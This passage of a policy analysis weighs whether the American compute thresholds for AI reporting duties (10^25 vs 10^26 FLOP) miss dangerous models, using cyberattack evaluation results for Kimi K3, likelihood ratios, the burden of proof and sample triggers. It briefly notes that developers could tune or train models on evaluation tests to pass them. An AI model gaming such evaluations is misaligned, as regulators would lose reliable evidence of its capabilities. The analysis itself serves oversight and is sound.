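| The help could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | None | A worked-out path from the ability to the harm |
| A lower threshold would reduce the risk | None | Evidence that the developer would comply and that the duties would matter |

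One success in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The result proves that the model can finish the attack, but not that it can do so reliably enough for the risk to be "material".

The third proposition raises a legal problem. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines one kind of dangerous help as assistance with a weapon "that is not publicly available". An open-weight developer could argue that any help its model gives is publicly available once people can download the model. A court would probably compare the model with what attackers had before its release, because accepting the developer's argument would exempt every open-weight model from that part of the definition. The part about cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight has no such wording, so it would be the safer basis for the claim.

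A lower threshold would prevent little harm from Kimi K3 itself. The bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Moonshot, but an American regulator would find it hard to make a Chinese company file reports, and people have already downloaded the model. The benefit therefore has to come from covering American developers whose models use similar amounts of compute.

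### One missed model or a class of them

The argument about Kimi K3 could at most show that the threshold misses one dangerous model, and it doesn't yet show that because the model hasn't been proven dangerous. Even if it were, that wouldn't show that models below 10^26 are dangerous as a class. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro can't show that either without compute figures for those models.

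Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add about 53 models, the same ones that raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would release. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as covering a harmless one, covering all 53 is justified when at least 2 of them are dangerous. One is just too few, because 1 × 50 is less than 52 × 1. If a miss is 13 times as bad, at least 4 must be dangerous, and if it is 5 times as bad, at least 9.

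Both cases therefore concern the same group of models, so evidence in one bears on the other. If Kimi K3 proved dangerous and had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, it would count against Sacks's position as well as the American thresholds. If it was trained with fewer than 10^25, neither threshold would catch it, so it would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### When the evidence points both ways

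Evidence that seems to conflict may concern different models or different years. For example, the 2024 reports of harmless models above 10^25 FLOP can be right, and so can an efficiency trend that suggests danger at that level in 2026. The first step is therefore to check which models and years each piece of evidence covers, before weighing one piece against another.

If the conflict is real, analysts can ask how many times more likely each result would be if the model were dangerous than if it were harmless. This ratio shows how far the result should change their opinion, and a ratio of 1 means it should not change it at all. All the percentages in this example for Kimi K3 are invented, and the last row assumes that no report has tied the model to a serious incident.

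| Result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished "The Last Ones" at least once in 10 attempts | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Never gained full control in the Chrome tests | 40% | 95% | 0.42 |
| No serious incident reported | 90% | 99% | 0.91 |

Suppose efficiency trends alone suggest a 10% chance that such a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by all three ratios gives about 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance. The absence of incidents barely changes the answer, because an attack with a downloaded model probably wouldn't show up in the records. One set of tests raises the estimate and the other lowers it, but the success has the larger effect.

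Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten news stories about one incident count as one piece. The same testers ran both sets of cyber tests, so poor elicitation could have weakened both, and the negative Chrome result should get less weight than its ratio alone would give it.

The threshold misses a dangerous model only if both propositions are true. If the chance that Kimi K3 is below 10^26 is 82% and the chance that it is dangerous is 23%, the chance of both is about 19%, assuming the two are independent. Strong evidence about compute can't make up for weak evidence about danger. American civil courts usually ask whether each element is more likely than not, so a party can win with two elements at 60% each, even though the chance that both are true is only 36% if they are independent. A regulator weighing costs should use the combined figure.

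### How the target and the burden change the verdicts

The table takes its relative targets from two rules that others proposed. The rule for the 10^25 dispute covers the 15 or so most advanced models, and the rule for Kimi K3 covers models within 12 months of the best.

| Claim | Target | If the critic must persuade | If the threshold's defender must persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 catches too many | Absolute | Fails without tests of the models between 10^25 and 10^26 | The defender fails too, for the same reason |
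| 10^25 catches too many | Relative | Probably succeeds, since about 62 of 77 covered models would be outside the target | The defender probably fails |
| 10^26 misses Kimi K3 | Absolute | Fails, at about 19% on the invented figures | The defender fails, because the tests don't show that Kimi K3 is harmless |
| 10^26 misses Kimi K3 | Relative | Probably succeeds for this one model | The defender probably fails |

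Under an absolute target, the evidence is too thin to settle either dispute, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the thresholds already in American law. Sacks attacked the number, but if changes to existing rules need justifying, Anthropic has to justify 10^25. The framework says only that its scope reflects the company's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". Anthropic is well placed to say more, because it has compute records and evaluation results for its own older models. Publishing both for the models between 10^25 and 10^26 would help either to support its proposal or to refute it.

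The relative verdict on Kimi K3 depends partly on timing. The first model finished "The Last Ones" in tests published in April 2026, and Kimi K3 finished it in July. That fits Amodei's remark, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

### Remedies that leave the number alone

A regulator that can designate a single model doesn't need to know how much compute went into it. For Kimi K3, that removes the weakest part of the proof, its compute, and leaves only the danger to establish. The evidence should include a success that a second team has repeated, a baseline showing what attackers could do without the model, and a plausible path to serious harm. The European Commission can designate single models, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for this. A provision for exempting single models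 would work the same way in reverse. The developer would have to supply failed attempts to demonstrate danger, and these would have to meet the strict standard for negative results.

A capability test would suit a legislature that expects the link between compute and danger to weaken. Anthropic itself suggests in the framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The legislature would need evidence about the test, especially how often it misses dangerous models and flags harmless ones. Suppose that 5 of the 53 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag 4 or 5 dangerous models and about 5 harmless ones, so around half of the flagged models would be harmless even though the test sounds accurate. Measuring those error rates requires models already known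 to be dangerous, and few exist. Developers could also tune models to pass the test, much as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* warns that they may aim just below a compute threshold.

A spending or revenue test is the remedy that best fits Sacks's complaint, but much depends on how the test is designed. This table compares three designs using two invented companies, each with a model above the relevant compute threshold.

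| Rule | Start-up with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI | Firm with $600 million a year in AI revenue that spends $100 million a year on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework: revenue or spending | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer: revenue and spending over three years | Not covered as large | Not covered as large |
| SB 53, large developer: revenue only | Not covered as large | Covered as large |

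Replacing "or" with "and" in Anthropic's framework would exempt both companies without changing the 10^25 threshold. To justify that, supporters would need to list the developers it would exempt and show that such firms rarely build dangerous models. Financial cutoffs often come from bargaining instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that SB 53's authors raised its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. A financial test can also miss dangerous models trained by small companies. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by keeping light reporting duties for every developer above the compute threshold.

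Exempting a group, such as video generators or models that newer ones have long overtaken, requires evidence that the whole group is harmless and a boundary that developers can't easily cross to avoid the rule. If testers cleared all 20 existing members of a group, up to 14% of future members could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. That would be low enough to exempt the group from a licence, where the earlier limit was 17%, but not from a reporting duty, where it was 2%. Reporting is a small burden, so exempting a group from it gains little.

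### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a provision in the rule that specifies which test results would raise or lower the threshold. Because legislators set it before anyone knows the results, neither side can reinterpret the target or the standard afterwards.

Both sample triggers count a model as dangerous if it completes a named simulated attack in at least 3 of 59 attempts, with its safeguards off and good tools, and a second team repeats the result. Independent experts would choose the attack beforehand, and it would have to be hard enough that completing it implies a real chance of a billion-dollar incident. "The Last Ones" would be too easy because it has no active defenders. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would reach 3 successes in about 94% of 59-attempt tests, and one that succeeds 1% of the time would do so in about 2%.

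The sample trigger for raising a threshold reads: "The threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 if two yearly rounds of testing in a row find that no more than 2% of the models between those numbers are dangerous. A model whose developer refuses access counts as dangerous. The regulator will designate any dangerous model individually."

The sample trigger for lowering a threshold reads: "Reporting duties extend from 10^26 down to 10^25, after 90 days, if testing finds that more than 2% of the models between those numbers are dangerous and they come from at least two developers. The extension ends after two years unless new tests confirm it."

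The 2% limit comes from treating a miss as 50 times as bad as a false positive, and it allows one dangerous model out of 53. A legislature that gave misses less weight, or imposed heavier duties, would choose a higher limit. Requiring two clean rounds before an increase stops a single borderline model from moving the threshold up and down every year. For 53 models, a round would take 3,127 attempts, or about $270,000 at the $85 a run that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Building the simulation would cost more, and testers would have to replace it regularly, because developers could train on it and network defences change. Testers would also need compute records or good estimates for every model to know which to count. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could adopt only a trigger for raising the threshold, so Congress would have to write the trigger for lowering it into the law.

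Neither trigger would have been met in 2026. No one has run a full round of tests on the models between 10^25 and 10^26, so Sacks's side couldn't have met the condition for an increase. The evidence for a decrease is one success by Kimi K3 in 10 attempts at an attack that is too easy. Kimi K3's compute figure is also uncertain, and there is no second model with a similar result. The next steps for testers are to obtain Moonshot's token count, run 59 attempts on a defended network, and put GLM-5.3 through the same test.
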